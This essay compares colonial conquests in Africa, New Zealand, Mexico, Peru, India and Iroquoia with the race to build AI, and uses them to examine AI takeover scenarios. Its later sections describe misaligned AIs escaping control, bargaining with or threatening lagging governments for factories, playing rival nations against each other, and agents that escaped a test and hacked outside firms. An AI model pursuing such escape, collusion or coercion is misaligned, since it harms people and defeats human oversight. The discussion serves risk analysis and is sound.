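If n rulers compete for a prize P and all face the same unit cost c, the equations give a total effort of P(n − 1)/(nc). With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, two rulers each exert 25 units of effort, for a total of 50, while five each exert 16, for a total of 80. Adding rivals may make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it also makes them collectively better armed against everyone else.

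### Did Europeans really have the better armies?

The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes the military part of this story in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military advantage before the Industrial Revolution and that their opponents usually closed any gap quickly. In Asia and Africa, Europeans got ahead largely through "deference and subordination" to stronger rulers. In the Americas, according to the publisher's summary on the London Review Bookshop's website, disease explains their expansion better than superior arms do. The Asian Review of Books' review notes that the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite the town's European-style fortifications.

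*Empires of the Weak* reads like a refutation of Hoffman, according to a review in the New York Journal of Books, though Sharman does not seem to have read him. Hoffman and Sharman disagree about the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Hoffman compares the firing rates of French soldiers with those of earlier French soldiers. This shows that European armies improved, but not that the few men a European power could ship to Asia could match a Mughal or Ottoman army. The European defeats Sharman describes are better evidence on that question.

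The disagreement between Hoffman and Sharman matters less for later conquests. Few historians doubt that industrial Europe was far better armed than most of the peoples it conquered in the nineteenth century, and Hoffman needs only to show that earlier rivalry contributed to that lead. The tournament model is a weak explanation for the destruction of native societies in the Americas, where epidemics caused most of the deaths, and a much better one for the conquest of the African interior. If Sharman is right, the rivals took some three centuries to build a decisive advantage over the strongest Asian and African states. It is unclear whether people would have anything like that long with competing AIs.

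### Seizing land to keep others out

Better weapons reduced conquerors' losses, and rivalry gave governments a reason to hurry. Suppose again that a territory is worth 100 to each of two empires and that its inhabitants can impose losses of 120 on whoever takes it. An empire with no rival would leave it alone, because conquest would bring a net loss of 20. Now suppose that each empire would lose 40 if the other took the land, perhaps through lost trade or a threat to a sea route. Each would then rather take the land and lose 20 than let its rival take it and lose 40.

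Both empires would most like the territory to stay independent, but either may invade because it suspects the other is about to. The inhabitants now have to impose losses of more than 140 to be sure of deterring them. If the losses would be below 100, the empires want the land anyway, and rivalry only makes them invade sooner.

Africa is the clearest example of rapid conquest. For nearly four centuries Europeans had mostly kept to the coast, with trading forts and a few settler colonies. Albert Adu Boahen, in *L'Afrique Face au Défi Colonial*, a chapter of UNESCO's history of the continent, estimates that Africans still governed about 80 percent of it in 1880, under their own kings, queens and clan heads. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914* puts the European share at barely 20 percent in that year and over 90 percent in 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia remained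 independent. Between those dates, Europeans took an area larger than France each year on average.

Saylor Academy's *Scramble for Africa* reports that 10 percent of Africa was under formal European rule in 1870 and almost 90 percent in 1914. The timeline *Scramble for Africa* places most of the conquest in the two decades after the Berlin conference of 1884–85. The conference set rules for new claims on the coast, but they did nothing to slow the conquest.

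The Macmillan account attributes much of the rush to governments' worry that they would miss out on what Leopold II of Belgium called "a piece of that magnificent African cake". Timing alone cannot prove this, because quinine, river steamers and breech-loading rifles also made the interior easier to invade in these decades. The sharp rise in British treaty-making with African rulers after 1883, which Paine and colleagues recorded, is better evidence, because signing treaties required no new weapons. Sharman argues that nineteenth-century empires often "did little to advance the military or economic power" of the nations that built them. Sharman attributes this expansion to prestige, but fear of rivals would also have led governments to take colonies of little use to them.

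The rules that European powers shared made the race for territory worse. If governments respect the first recognised claim, each has a reason to claim early. A rule that reduced wars between Europeans could therefore shorten the time native peoples had to prepare.

New Zealand shows how much a rival could matter, though accounts of the rivalry can easily exaggerate its effect. In 1838 the French whaling captain Jean François Langlois made what Te Ara's *Akaroa settlement* calls a dubious purchase of land from Māori on Banks Peninsula, in the South Island. He founded a company in France to settle it, and King Louis-Philippe agreed to help. A naval officer, Charles Lavaud, sailed for New Zealand early in 1840, and an emigrant ship with fewer than sixty settlers followed.

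The French were too late. William Hobson, sent by the British government in 1839, signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs on 6 February 1840. On 21 May he claimed the South Island. Two Māori signed the treaty at Akaroa only at the end of that month, according to NZHistory's *French pipped at Akaroa*, so he claimed the island before they had consented. Lavaud learned in July that the islands were British, and he accepted that France could not found a colony there without causing hostility. When the settlers arrived in August, a British flag was flying over Akaroa.

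An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *The "Race for Akaroa"* (1966) rejects the popular myth that a British warship, the *Britomart*, raced the French to Akaroa and won, since the ship went to assert a sovereignty that Hobson had already proclaimed. The main pressure for annexation came from Britain itself. Massey University Press' *Extract from Becoming Aotearoa* describes how the entrepreneur Edward Gibbon Wakefield persuaded investors and politicians to back a private scheme to colonise New Zealand. By 1839 the British government had given way to the colonisers.

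Still, the fear of France was real. The LitRes ebook of T. L. Buick's *The Treaty of Waitangi* reproduces a letter warning a British minister that France might deny Britain's right to colonise the islands or claim an equal right for itself. The writers said the question had been raised in France because Britain's own published documents seemed to disclaim sovereignty. According to Te Ara, historians still dispute what France intended, but French interest "speeded up" the British decision. Britain would probably have annexed New Zealand anyway, somewhat later. Even a short delay might have mattered for Māori, because it would have given them longer to strengthen their own government and bargain over terms.

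### The race to build AI

AI companies also describe themselves as unable to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the option to buy time as the technology advances. In the letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, an OpenAI researcher, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

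In the prisoner's dilemma that headline refers to, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in Hoffman's tournament. The two empires facing losses of 120 had a different problem, because each would have held back if it could have trusted the other to do the same. The letter's signatories describe their employers as being in the empires' position. If they are right, a reliable way to check on rivals could end the race. If the companies would keep racing even when they knew the others had stopped, someone would have to force them to slow down.

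Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to think both are needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company so that outsiders can verify its commitments, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then between governments. In November, he announced a first restraint that did not depend on rivals. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. He called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

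Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

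Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

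These estimates also cast doubt on Amodei's description of the sacrifice. If six weeks without pretraining sets Anthropic back only a few days, it can easily absorb the delay, and the episode is little evidence of whether a company could survive a real stop. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. The companies made other sacrifices, however. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, says Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September, which by OpenAI's account put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Companies can evidently pause on their own for a few weeks, but neither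 Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that it would accept losing the lead.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government could have made the same argument for annexing New Zealand before France did. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, illustrated the reasoning with numbers. If a company thinks that fast development has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 percent in a rival's, it will think that stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But if two companies each believe this about the other, both race, and at least one of them is wrong. The race may also leave each company less time for safety work, so that neither reaches the 80 percent it expected.

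Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers favour responsible companies, which pushes others to copy them. Rivals in Hoffman's tournament likewise got better at whatever won the prize. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws others into the race to superintelligence. Lifland doubts that any American arrangement would provide enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international deal.

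One important difference from the colonial powers is that the racers here are companies and governments run by people, and the AI systems they are racing to build are more like the muskets and warships than the kings. European rulers had no reason to fear that their weapons would take power from them, and they could shift most of the burden of conquest onto peoples overseas. AI developers would lose along with everyone else if they built a misaligned AI that took control, so they have a motive for restraint that the kings lacked.

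The race among humans to build AI therefore supports only part of the colonial argument. It makes very capable AIs more likely to exist before people know how to align them, and it may lead governments to hand them power early. It is not evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would race one another. In the best-known incident of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents worked together, escaping a test environment and breaking into outside companies in pursuit of a better score. Amodei wrote that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group. Misaligned AIs with different goals might still arm against each other and grab resources as the empires did, but no one has yet observed such a contest.

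## Divided invaders and their local allies in Mexico, Peru and India

European governments competed for colonies from a distance, but in Mexico and Peru the invaders also fought one another early in their conquests. They were always a tiny minority, and they won by joining wars that local states were already fighting. In southern India, two European trading companies later joined such wars on opposite sides.

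### Two Spanish armies in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. The Aztec Empire, which Moctezuma ruled from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had several million people. In September Cortés entered Tlaxcala, a state that had kept the empire out for decades. *Native conquistadors*, by the archaeologist David Carballo (2021), describes two battles there before the Tlaxcalans allied with him. The historian Charles Gibson writes in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that they joined Cortés only after losing to him, and after smaller towns such as Cempoala had already joined. They then gave him tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a refuge, and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. In November he reached Tenochtitlan, and he soon took Moctezuma hostage.

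Velázquez sent an army to arrest Cortés. It sailed in March 1520 under Pánfilo de Narváez, with 600 to 800 Spaniards and about a thousand native people in 19 ships, according to Brokmann (2020), in *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez*. Fitch (2004), in *The Narváez Expedition*, puts the force at over a thousand soldiers. She adds that native people began to revolt when they learned that Narváez regarded Cortés as a traitor to the king.

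Cortés left a garrison in the capital and marched to the coast. Each captain tried to win over the other's men. According to *La derrota de Narváez* (Martínez 2020), Narváez wrote without success to a relative by marriage in Cortés's army, while Cortés sent promises and gifts into Narváez's camp. Some of the Spaniards argued that the country was big enough for both captains, and Narváez jailed one of these men.

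The battle took place in late May. In *Cortés Defeats Narváez*, an extract from a letter to the emperor Charles V, Cortés says that he attacked with 250 men on foot, and that Narváez came out to meet him with 80 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers. He describes the attack as an arrest, in which he sent 80 men under his chief constable to seize Narváez and followed with the other 170 in case anyone resisted. He won quickly, and most of the defeated army joined him, so he marched back to Tenochtitlan with several times as many men as he had brought.

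He found the city in revolt because the garrison had massacred people at a religious festival. Moctezuma died in the fighting, and Spanish and native accounts differ on which side killed him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled with heavy losses, and Tlaxcala took in the survivors. Tlaxcala had never belonged to the Aztec empire. It had long been at war with the Aztecs, and had allied with the Spaniards about nine months earlier to fight that war. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to describe it as a city that was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs, and to date the alliance to this retreat.

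The final siege began in late May 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers at under one percent in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most of the rest spoke Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and many had been subjects of the empire until recently. At the end of June the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the besiegers then went home to their families and fields. They came back in July, when hunger and smallpox were wearing the city down, and the last emperor surrendered on 13 August.

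### Civil wars in Peru

Francisco Pizarro climbed into the Inca highlands in November 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years earlier, and two of his sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, had fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huáscar. Atahualpa was camped with tens of thousands of soldiers outside the town of Cajamarca, and he agreed to meet the Spaniards in its square.

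On 16 November Atahualpa arrived with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. The Spaniards, hidden in the buildings around the square, rode out, cut down the attendants and took him prisoner. Kokotajlo attributes the killing to a volley of gunfire, but Pizarro had only a few small cannon and perhaps a dozen handguns, and his men did most of the killing with swords and horses.

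From captivity, Atahualpa had Huáscar killed. He also paid the Spaniards a huge ransom in gold and silver, but they executed him in July 1533. Huáscar's supporters in Cuzco, the capital, saw this as the removal of a usurper. Pizarro entered the city that November with their help and recognised Manco, another of Huayna Capac's sons, as emperor. In the north the Cañari, a people Atahualpa had punished for siding with Huáscar, sent thousands of warriors to march with another Spanish captain. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Jason Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, takes this figure from George Lovell's history of the northern campaign.

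More Spaniards arrived to claim a share. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Mexico, landed in 1534 with his own army and lost much of it in the snow of the high Andes. He then found that Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, had got there first. Almagro bought Alvarado's ships and men, and Alvarado went back to Guatemala.

Manco rebelled in 1536. He besieged Cuzco, which fewer than 200 Spaniards held with Andean allies, and his armies wiped out four columns of reinforcements. The siege was failing when Almagro returned from an expedition to Chile in 1537 and seized the city from Pizarro's brothers. They defeated and executed him the next year, and his supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. Andean soldiers fought on various sides of these wars, according to R. Alan Covey, another of the historians Dyck reviews. The last independent Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

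### Two companies in southern India

All these Spaniards served one king, who could appoint governors, pardon rebels and confirm titles to land. Mexico and Peru therefore show that conquerors from a single empire can fight among themselves and still finish the conquest. They are much weaker evidence about rival empires, whose soldiers had no common ruler. Southern India in the 1740s and 1750s is a better test of what happens when the invaders come from rival empires.

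The British and French East India companies both traded from forts on India's southeast coast. When their governments went to war in Europe, the French company took the British fort at Madras in 1746. The nawab, or governor, of the surrounding Carnatic region sent an army to take it from the French. About a thousand French-led soldiers, most of them Indians drilled in European tactics, beat a force some ten times as large. A peace treaty returned Madras to the British in 1748. Both companies now had trained troops, and Indian rulers had seen such troops defeat a much larger army.

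That year the nizam of Hyderabad, the Carnatic's overlord, died, and his son and grandson both claimed his throne. Chanda Sahib, a relative of an earlier nawab of the Carnatic, wanted to replace the reigning one. Joseph-François Dupleix, the governor of the French settlements, backed the grandson and Chanda Sahib. In August 1749 their combined army killed the nawab in battle. The nawab's son Muhammad Ali fled to the fortress of Trichinopoly and turned to the British, who also supported the nizam's son.

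The French candidates did well at first. By early 1751 the nizam's son and grandson had both died violently, and a French officer put another member of the family, Salabat Jang, on the throne of Hyderabad. Chanda Sahib was besieging Trichinopoly when Robert Clive, a young officer of the British company, led 200 British and 300 Indian soldiers to the Carnatic's capital, Arcot. Clive took the city and held it for fifty days against the troops Chanda Sahib sent to recover it. In 1752 the French force at Trichinopoly surrendered, and one of Muhammad Ali's Indian allies had Chanda Sahib beheaded.

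Britain and France were officially at peace throughout these campaigns. In 1754 the French company recalled Dupleix because his wars had cost too much, and the two companies agreed to stay out of Indian rulers' disputes. Britain and France were at war again within two years. By 1761 the British had captured the main French settlement, and no European rival could challenge them in the region.

### Why the invaders did the dividing

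Kokotajlo was puzzled that no local ruler prevailed by playing the quarrelling invaders off against each other. Some tried. By Spanish accounts, Moctezuma secretly sent gifts to Narváez. Manco negotiated with Almagro in 1537, but they reached no agreement, and Almagro crowned Manco's half-brother instead. Manco later sheltered several of Almagro's supporters, who had fled the winning side. They stabbed him to death in the mid-1540s, apparently in the hope of a pardon.

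Manco's murder suggests one sense in which the invaders were, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "united in the ways that mattered". A Spaniard who had lost to other Spaniards could still change sides and share the spoils, as Narváez's men did. Only Spanish authorities could offer him a safe return home or lawful title to what he had taken. A native ruler could hire him for a while but could offer him little that he wanted more. These quarrels also tended to end quickly. Narváez lost only weeks after landing, so Moctezuma had very little time to use him.

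Kokotajlo himself stresses experience. The Spaniards had spent a generation conquering the Caribbean, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and their opponents had never met anyone like them. Kokotajlo doubts that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons expertly and then left, the warriors would have conquered Mexico. In a later comment he contrasts this with Japan, whose rulers knew from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming in 1853 and kept their leader well away from its commander. Inexperience probably helps explain why Atahualpa walked into the square at Cajamarca. It is a less convincing explanation for why Tlaxcala committed most of its army to the siege, because by then Tlaxcala had fought the Spaniards and then fed and sheltered them for months.

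Historians tend to reject the idea that a few Spaniards defeated huge native armies. Dyck writes that scholars have asked for centuries how they did it, and he calls the question misleading. In an essay for Oxford University Press, Restall treats the siege of Tenochtitlan as a largely Mexican war, though he blames the invaders' earlier massacres and slave raids for the upheaval that led to it. On the day the city fell, about a thousand Spaniards were in the country, and the city-states of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were best placed to dominate it. By that account, some local rulers did use the foreigners against a rival and end up in the strongest position, at least for a while.

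The historian Laura Matthew studied the native soldiers who went on to conquer Guatemala alongside the Spaniards. In the UNC Press Blog interview *Laura E. Matthew on Indigenous conquistadors and complex identities in Guatemala* (2012), she says such allies planned expeditions, raised troops and started alliances themselves, often for goals of their own. One group painted the campaign on a wall-sized cloth, with themselves as the main characters and the Spaniards in minor parts.

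Before long these people thought of themselves as conquistadors, and they asked the crown for rewards on the same form as Spanish veterans. None of them thought they were betraying "the natives", because no such group existed. Gibson had the impression that leading Tlaxcalans valued only Tlaxcala and cared little for the empire or for native people as a whole.

Disease is the main rival explanation, and Kokotajlo's post set off a long argument about it. One reader, Matthew Barnett, argued that Old World epidemics had already broken the American empires, so we can learn little from the conquests about what a small force can do with slightly better weapons and tactics. Kokotajlo replied that the Portuguese won in the Indian Ocean without help from disease, and that the Spaniards would have been far outnumbered even if epidemics had killed nine tenths of the population. If such a loss had cut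 an enemy from 10,000 times their size to 1,000 times, a small force would still have beaten a much larger one.

Barnett replied that a state that has lost nine tenths of its people barely exists, since nobody is left to command its armies or grow its food. Another reader said the dispute was about whether a state's power falls in proportion to its population or much faster. Kokotajlo conceded that his lesson might hold only in periods of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading several long histories. Judging by the title he gave, one of them seems to have been William Prescott's, written in the 1840s. Dyck wants historians to abandon Prescott's heroic version of the conquest.

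The dates support part of each case. Smallpox had not reached central Mexico when Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and seized Moctezuma. By Brokmann's account, it arrived with Narváez's expedition, many of whose native passengers were infected. The expedition, which Velázquez had sent to stop Cortés, therefore gave Cortés soldiers and brought the epidemic that weakened the city he was about to besiege. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, so it doesn't easily explain who won the siege, but it helps explain the following decades, when native populations kept falling and Spaniards kept arriving. In Peru, an epidemic struck before Pizarro's conquest and set off the civil war he exploited, although Covey gives less weight to disease and technology than earlier writers did.

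Steel and horses also mattered more than Kokotajlo allows. Another commenter quoted a military historian who puts native American armies thousands of years behind Old World armies in weaponry, and who thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Inca soldiers captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, but they had only a few years to adapt. Kokotajlo also claims that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home, but he overlooks the men who arrived later. The thousand Spaniards at Tenochtitlan were twice as many as had first landed, even though hundreds had died on the way.

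| | Mexico | Peru | Southern India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | From 1520, after the first alliances | Before Pizarro arrived | None on that scale |
| Weapons | Steel, horses and guns against stone | Steel, horses and guns against stone and bronze | Guns and cavalry on both sides, better-drilled European infantry |
| Reinforcements by sea | Narváez's army and later ships | Men from Panama, Mexico and Spain | Troops from Europe |
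| Allies with their own war | Tlaxcala, Tetzcoco and others | Huáscar's party, the Cañari | Rival claimants to two thrones |

Only the last two rows look alike in all three places. That is suggestive, but all three invasions succeeded, and invaders who failed may have had the same advantages. Failures are easy to find, though Kokotajlo says the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. Alvarado's march failed, and the Welsers, a German banking family, ran a colony in Venezuela that lasted less than thirty years. Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, found neither a rich empire nor lasting allies, and drowned. Only four of those men are known to have returned to Spanish territory.

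### What happened to the allies

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies, violating treaties. Carballo suggests that the two sides had also meant different things by an alliance. In central Mexico, a victorious city taxed the places it defeated but mostly let them run their own politics and religion. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect a similar arrangement, with themselves among the winners, but Spain was building an empire that governed directly.

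Tlaxcala did better than most. Charles V gave it the title of city in 1535, and the crown did not grant its people's labour and tribute to individual Spaniards, as it did elsewhere. Carballo emphasises that it won partial autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic". The Tlaxcalans worked for this by sending delegations to Spain and presenting themselves as loyal from the first day, leaving out their battles against the Spaniards in 1519. One of their illustrated histories shows local people bringing Cortés turkeys, whereas a huge map painted by their Otomi neighbours shows horsemen beheading people.

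Gibson thinks historians have exaggerated Tlaxcala's privileges. Many were purely honorary. The most valuable one on paper was an exemption from tribute, but the Spanish authorities never put it into effect, and the Tlaxcalans paid every year from 1521. They were also exempt from compulsory labour outside their province, but still had to help build the cathedral at Puebla. Around 1550 their town council was strong enough to keep most outsiders out. By the end of the century settlers had taken land despite royal decrees, and their cattle trampled the crops. The population had shrunk while the tribute rose. When the council could not pay, the Spaniards jailed its officials, and government stopped for months.

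In the eighteenth century the Tlaxcalans were still reminding the crown of its debt to them, as a file of royal concessions in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows. The native conquistadors in Guatemala also kept privileges and self-government until the nineteenth century. The Kaqchikel, a Maya people who had joined Alvarado against their neighbours, got much less. They rose against the Spaniards, lost, and rose again in the 1530s.

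In India, Muhammad Ali kept his throne until he died in 1795, but he ran up enormous debts to the British company and its employees, partly to pay for the troops that protected him. The company took over the Carnatic's government in 1801. Salabat Jang gave the French the revenue of several coastal districts in return for soldiers, but in 1759, when the French were losing, he made a treaty with the British. He could change protectors, though his successors found it increasingly hard to do without one.

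### Inviting AIs in

Writers on AI risk use these cases to explain how an AI with little physical power of its own might gain a great deal. In the 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, how misaligned AIs might take over. Shulman replied that the conquistadors had become a rallying point for groups that already resented the Aztecs. Local people did nearly all the fighting and then gradually lost their own independence. He thinks human factions trying to manage things for themselves could likewise do much of the work of subjugating humanity. Shulman attributes the comparison to an OpenAI employee who had written about the conquistadors, evidently Kokotajlo, so his use of it is not independent support.

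In Shulman's scenario, the United States and its allies lead in AI, and some of their systems have escaped human control. Those systems could offer a country that is behind, such as China, Russia or North Korea, advanced technology in exchange for robot factories and data centres that the AIs would control. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check. A government that refused would have to worry that another would accept. Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that the AIs could add threats to the offer, and would probably negotiate better than any human politician.

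Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks AIs could take over without escaping. He argues that people could go on creating AIs even after suspecting this danger, just as native rulers saw the danger from Europeans and still invited them into their wars. He expects the choice to be harder with AIs, since people may not know which of them are misaligned. Southern India fits this pattern well. Muhammad Ali could side with the British company without trusting it, as long as he feared Chanda Sahib and the French more.

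Kokotajlo has sketched a version with the United States and China in these roles. Each country relies on misaligned AIs, which tell its people that the other side's AIs are worse. Most people suspect their own AIs but obey them anyway. The AIs then fight each other through the two countries until one AI, or a coalition, wins.

His sketch resembles India more than Mexico, because the AIs have different makers and perhaps different goals. Copies of a single model would be more like Cortés and Narváez. They might quarrel over tactics or timing, and a losing group could still join the winners. Shulman mentions that they might quarrel because some want to act before a newer generation replaces them.

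The analogy is weakest on who has control at the start. Muhammad Ali never controlled the British company's ships, recruits or money, whereas a government that deploys AIs can at first shut down the computers they run on and set some of the AIs to watch the others. Another participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo compared this to dictators guarding against coups by creating several security services that spy on one another. He added that such precautions are said to make armies less effective, so a government in an arms race might well skimp on them.

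## When rivalry between empires protected native peoples

In the summer of 1701 the Haudenosaunee made treaties with England and France sixteen days apart. The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations south of Lake Ontario, with the French colony on the St Lawrence River to their north and English New York to their east. For the next sixty years they practised play-off politics, winning concessions from each empire by maintaining the threat of siding with the other. Neither empire conquered them in that time, which is evidence that rivalry among powerful outsiders can help the weak.

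### Two treaties in one summer

The Haudenosaunee had insisted on their freedom to choose between the empires well before 1701. In 1684 a French army arrived to punish them for attacking France's native allies, while New York's governor claimed that their country belonged to the English king. Sickness had badly weakened the French force, and the Onondaga speaker Otreouti told its commander that his people depended on neither the French nor the English governor. "We have a power to go where we please," he said. *Iroquoia*, a history of the Haudenosaunee from 1630 to 1783, recounts the speech.

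The French returned in 1687, 1693 and 1696 and burned towns and food stores. The English, whom the Canadian Museum of History calls "unreliable allies", did little to stop them. The Haudenosaunee therefore came to the treaties of 1701 weakened, and they used one empire to insure against the other.

On 19 July 1701, Haudenosaunee leaders signed a deed, published by Six Nations as *July 19, 1701 Deed or Nanfan Treaty*, that gave the English king their beaver-hunting ground around the Great Lakes, some 800 miles by 400. They expected him to protect their right to hunt there forever. On 4 August they made peace with France and its native allies at Montreal, where 1,300 people from more than thirty nations had gathered, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Great Peace of Montreal (1701)*. The Haudenosaunee promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England and to accept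 a French settlement at Detroit. In return, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, they could trade freely and buy French goods at lower prices. They had therefore asked England to defend a hunting ground that France's allies were using, while promising France that they would stay out of any war over it.

The deed later harmed native peoples. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* describes it as a sale of land in exchange for protection and hunting rights. *Iroquoia* argues that the nations gave up no control and were asking an ally for help. English officials found it more useful to treat the deed as a transfer. In 1727 Cadwallader Colden of New York published a map that marked the region as conquered by the Five Nations, and therefore English, and left out the other peoples who had lived there.

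### What the competition paid

In the spring of 1711 some Onondaga leaders accepted a large present of weapons and ammunition from the French and let them build a trading house and chapel near their town. A few weeks later Peter Schuyler arrived from New York with an armed party to protest. He gave a present of his own, and other Onondaga leaders let him pull the building down. The town had received gifts from both empires and had no foreign fort. The next year New York's governor proposed an English fort, and the town's leaders refused.

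The Haudenosaunee also bargained over prices. In *The price of empire*, a study of the Great Lakes fur trade, Laird (1995) describes a 1712 meeting where their leaders told Schuyler that their alliance with the English was "Chiefly grounded upon Trade". A beaver skin had once bought a good woollen blanket but now bought hardly any gunpowder, and they warned that the alliance might break if prices stayed so high. Four years later the Seneca, the westernmost of the five nations, gave New York permission to trade at a bay on Lake Ontario where French traders were already working. By the end of that summer, several Seneca men were offering the French exclusive trade at two elk skins for a blanket and three for a gun.

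Prices at Hudson Bay give a better measure of how much native hunters gained from a second buyer. The economists Carlos and Lewis used the records of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm, to build an index of what native hunters received in goods for their furs. At the company's post of Fort Albany, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, while the price of a beaver pelt in London rose from about 5 shillings to about 8. The company evidently kept most of that gain. In 1732 the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and the index jumped to 81. At York Factory, another of the company's posts, the jump came in 1738, when La Vérendrye set up nearby, although London prices were no higher than two years earlier. Carlos and Lewis credit both the European market and French competition, but the timing suggests that hunters gained little from the market until a competitor arrived.

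Historians disagree about which empire sold goods more cheaply. French officials conceded that the English did, and *Iroquoia* accepts this. Laird compared costs and prices on both sides of the border and found that, with few exceptions, French traders matched their rivals on price and quality. If Laird is right, native customers had a real choice of supplier, which made their threats to switch more credible.

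The gains had limits. In the 1720s the French fortified a post at Niagara and the British built one at Oswego, on Lake Ontario. *Iroquoia* points out that traders from the west then no longer needed Haudenosaunee shelter and protection on the way to market. Haudenosaunee towns lost the presents they had received for providing them. The five nations also undercut one another, because each wanted Europeans to bring their goods to it. The Mohawks, who lived closest to New York, broke the promise of neutrality by joining two failed invasions of Canada, in 1709 and 1711. They then asked for an English fort to protect them from French revenge, and the fort attracted settlers. Around Hudson Bay, higher prices encouraged hunters to kill beaver faster than they could breed. Carlos and Lewis estimate that stocks fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest.

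### The price of an ally

In the partition example, two evenly matched empires divide a territory worth 100 rather than spend 20 each on a war. The example can also show why the Haudenosaunee were worth paying. Suppose an alliance with a native nation raises one empire's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. That empire then expects 70 − 20 = 50 from a war, and its rival expects 30 − 20 = 10. Both would rather accept any division that gives the first empire between 50 and 90 than fight. The midpoint of that range is 70, compared with 50 without the alliance.

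| Position of the nation | First empire's chance of winning | War is worth (first / second) | Midpoint of the bargain (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Allied with the first empire | 0.7 | 50 / 10 | 70 / 30 |
| Allied with the second empire | 0.3 | 10 / 50 | 30 / 70 |
| Any, after the second empire leaves | No war | – | 100 / 0 |

Each empire gets 70 if the nation is its ally and 30 if the nation joins its rival, so it should be willing to pay up to 40 for the alliance. If the two empires bid against each other, the price may rise nearly that high. The nation can also sell its neutrality. An empire gets 50 when the nation is neutral, 20 more than when the nation joins its rival, so each empire should be willing to pay up to 20 for that neutrality. The nation can again get up to 40 in total, without having to fight anyone. The Haudenosaunee did roughly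 this after 1701.

Bidding leaves both empires worse off. An empire that pays 40 for the ally is left with 30, the same as the loser, and both would have had 50 if neither had bid. They would therefore gain by agreeing not to compete. European governments did this with land, by accepting that only the power that had "discovered" a region could buy there, but they never managed it for long with gifts and trade.

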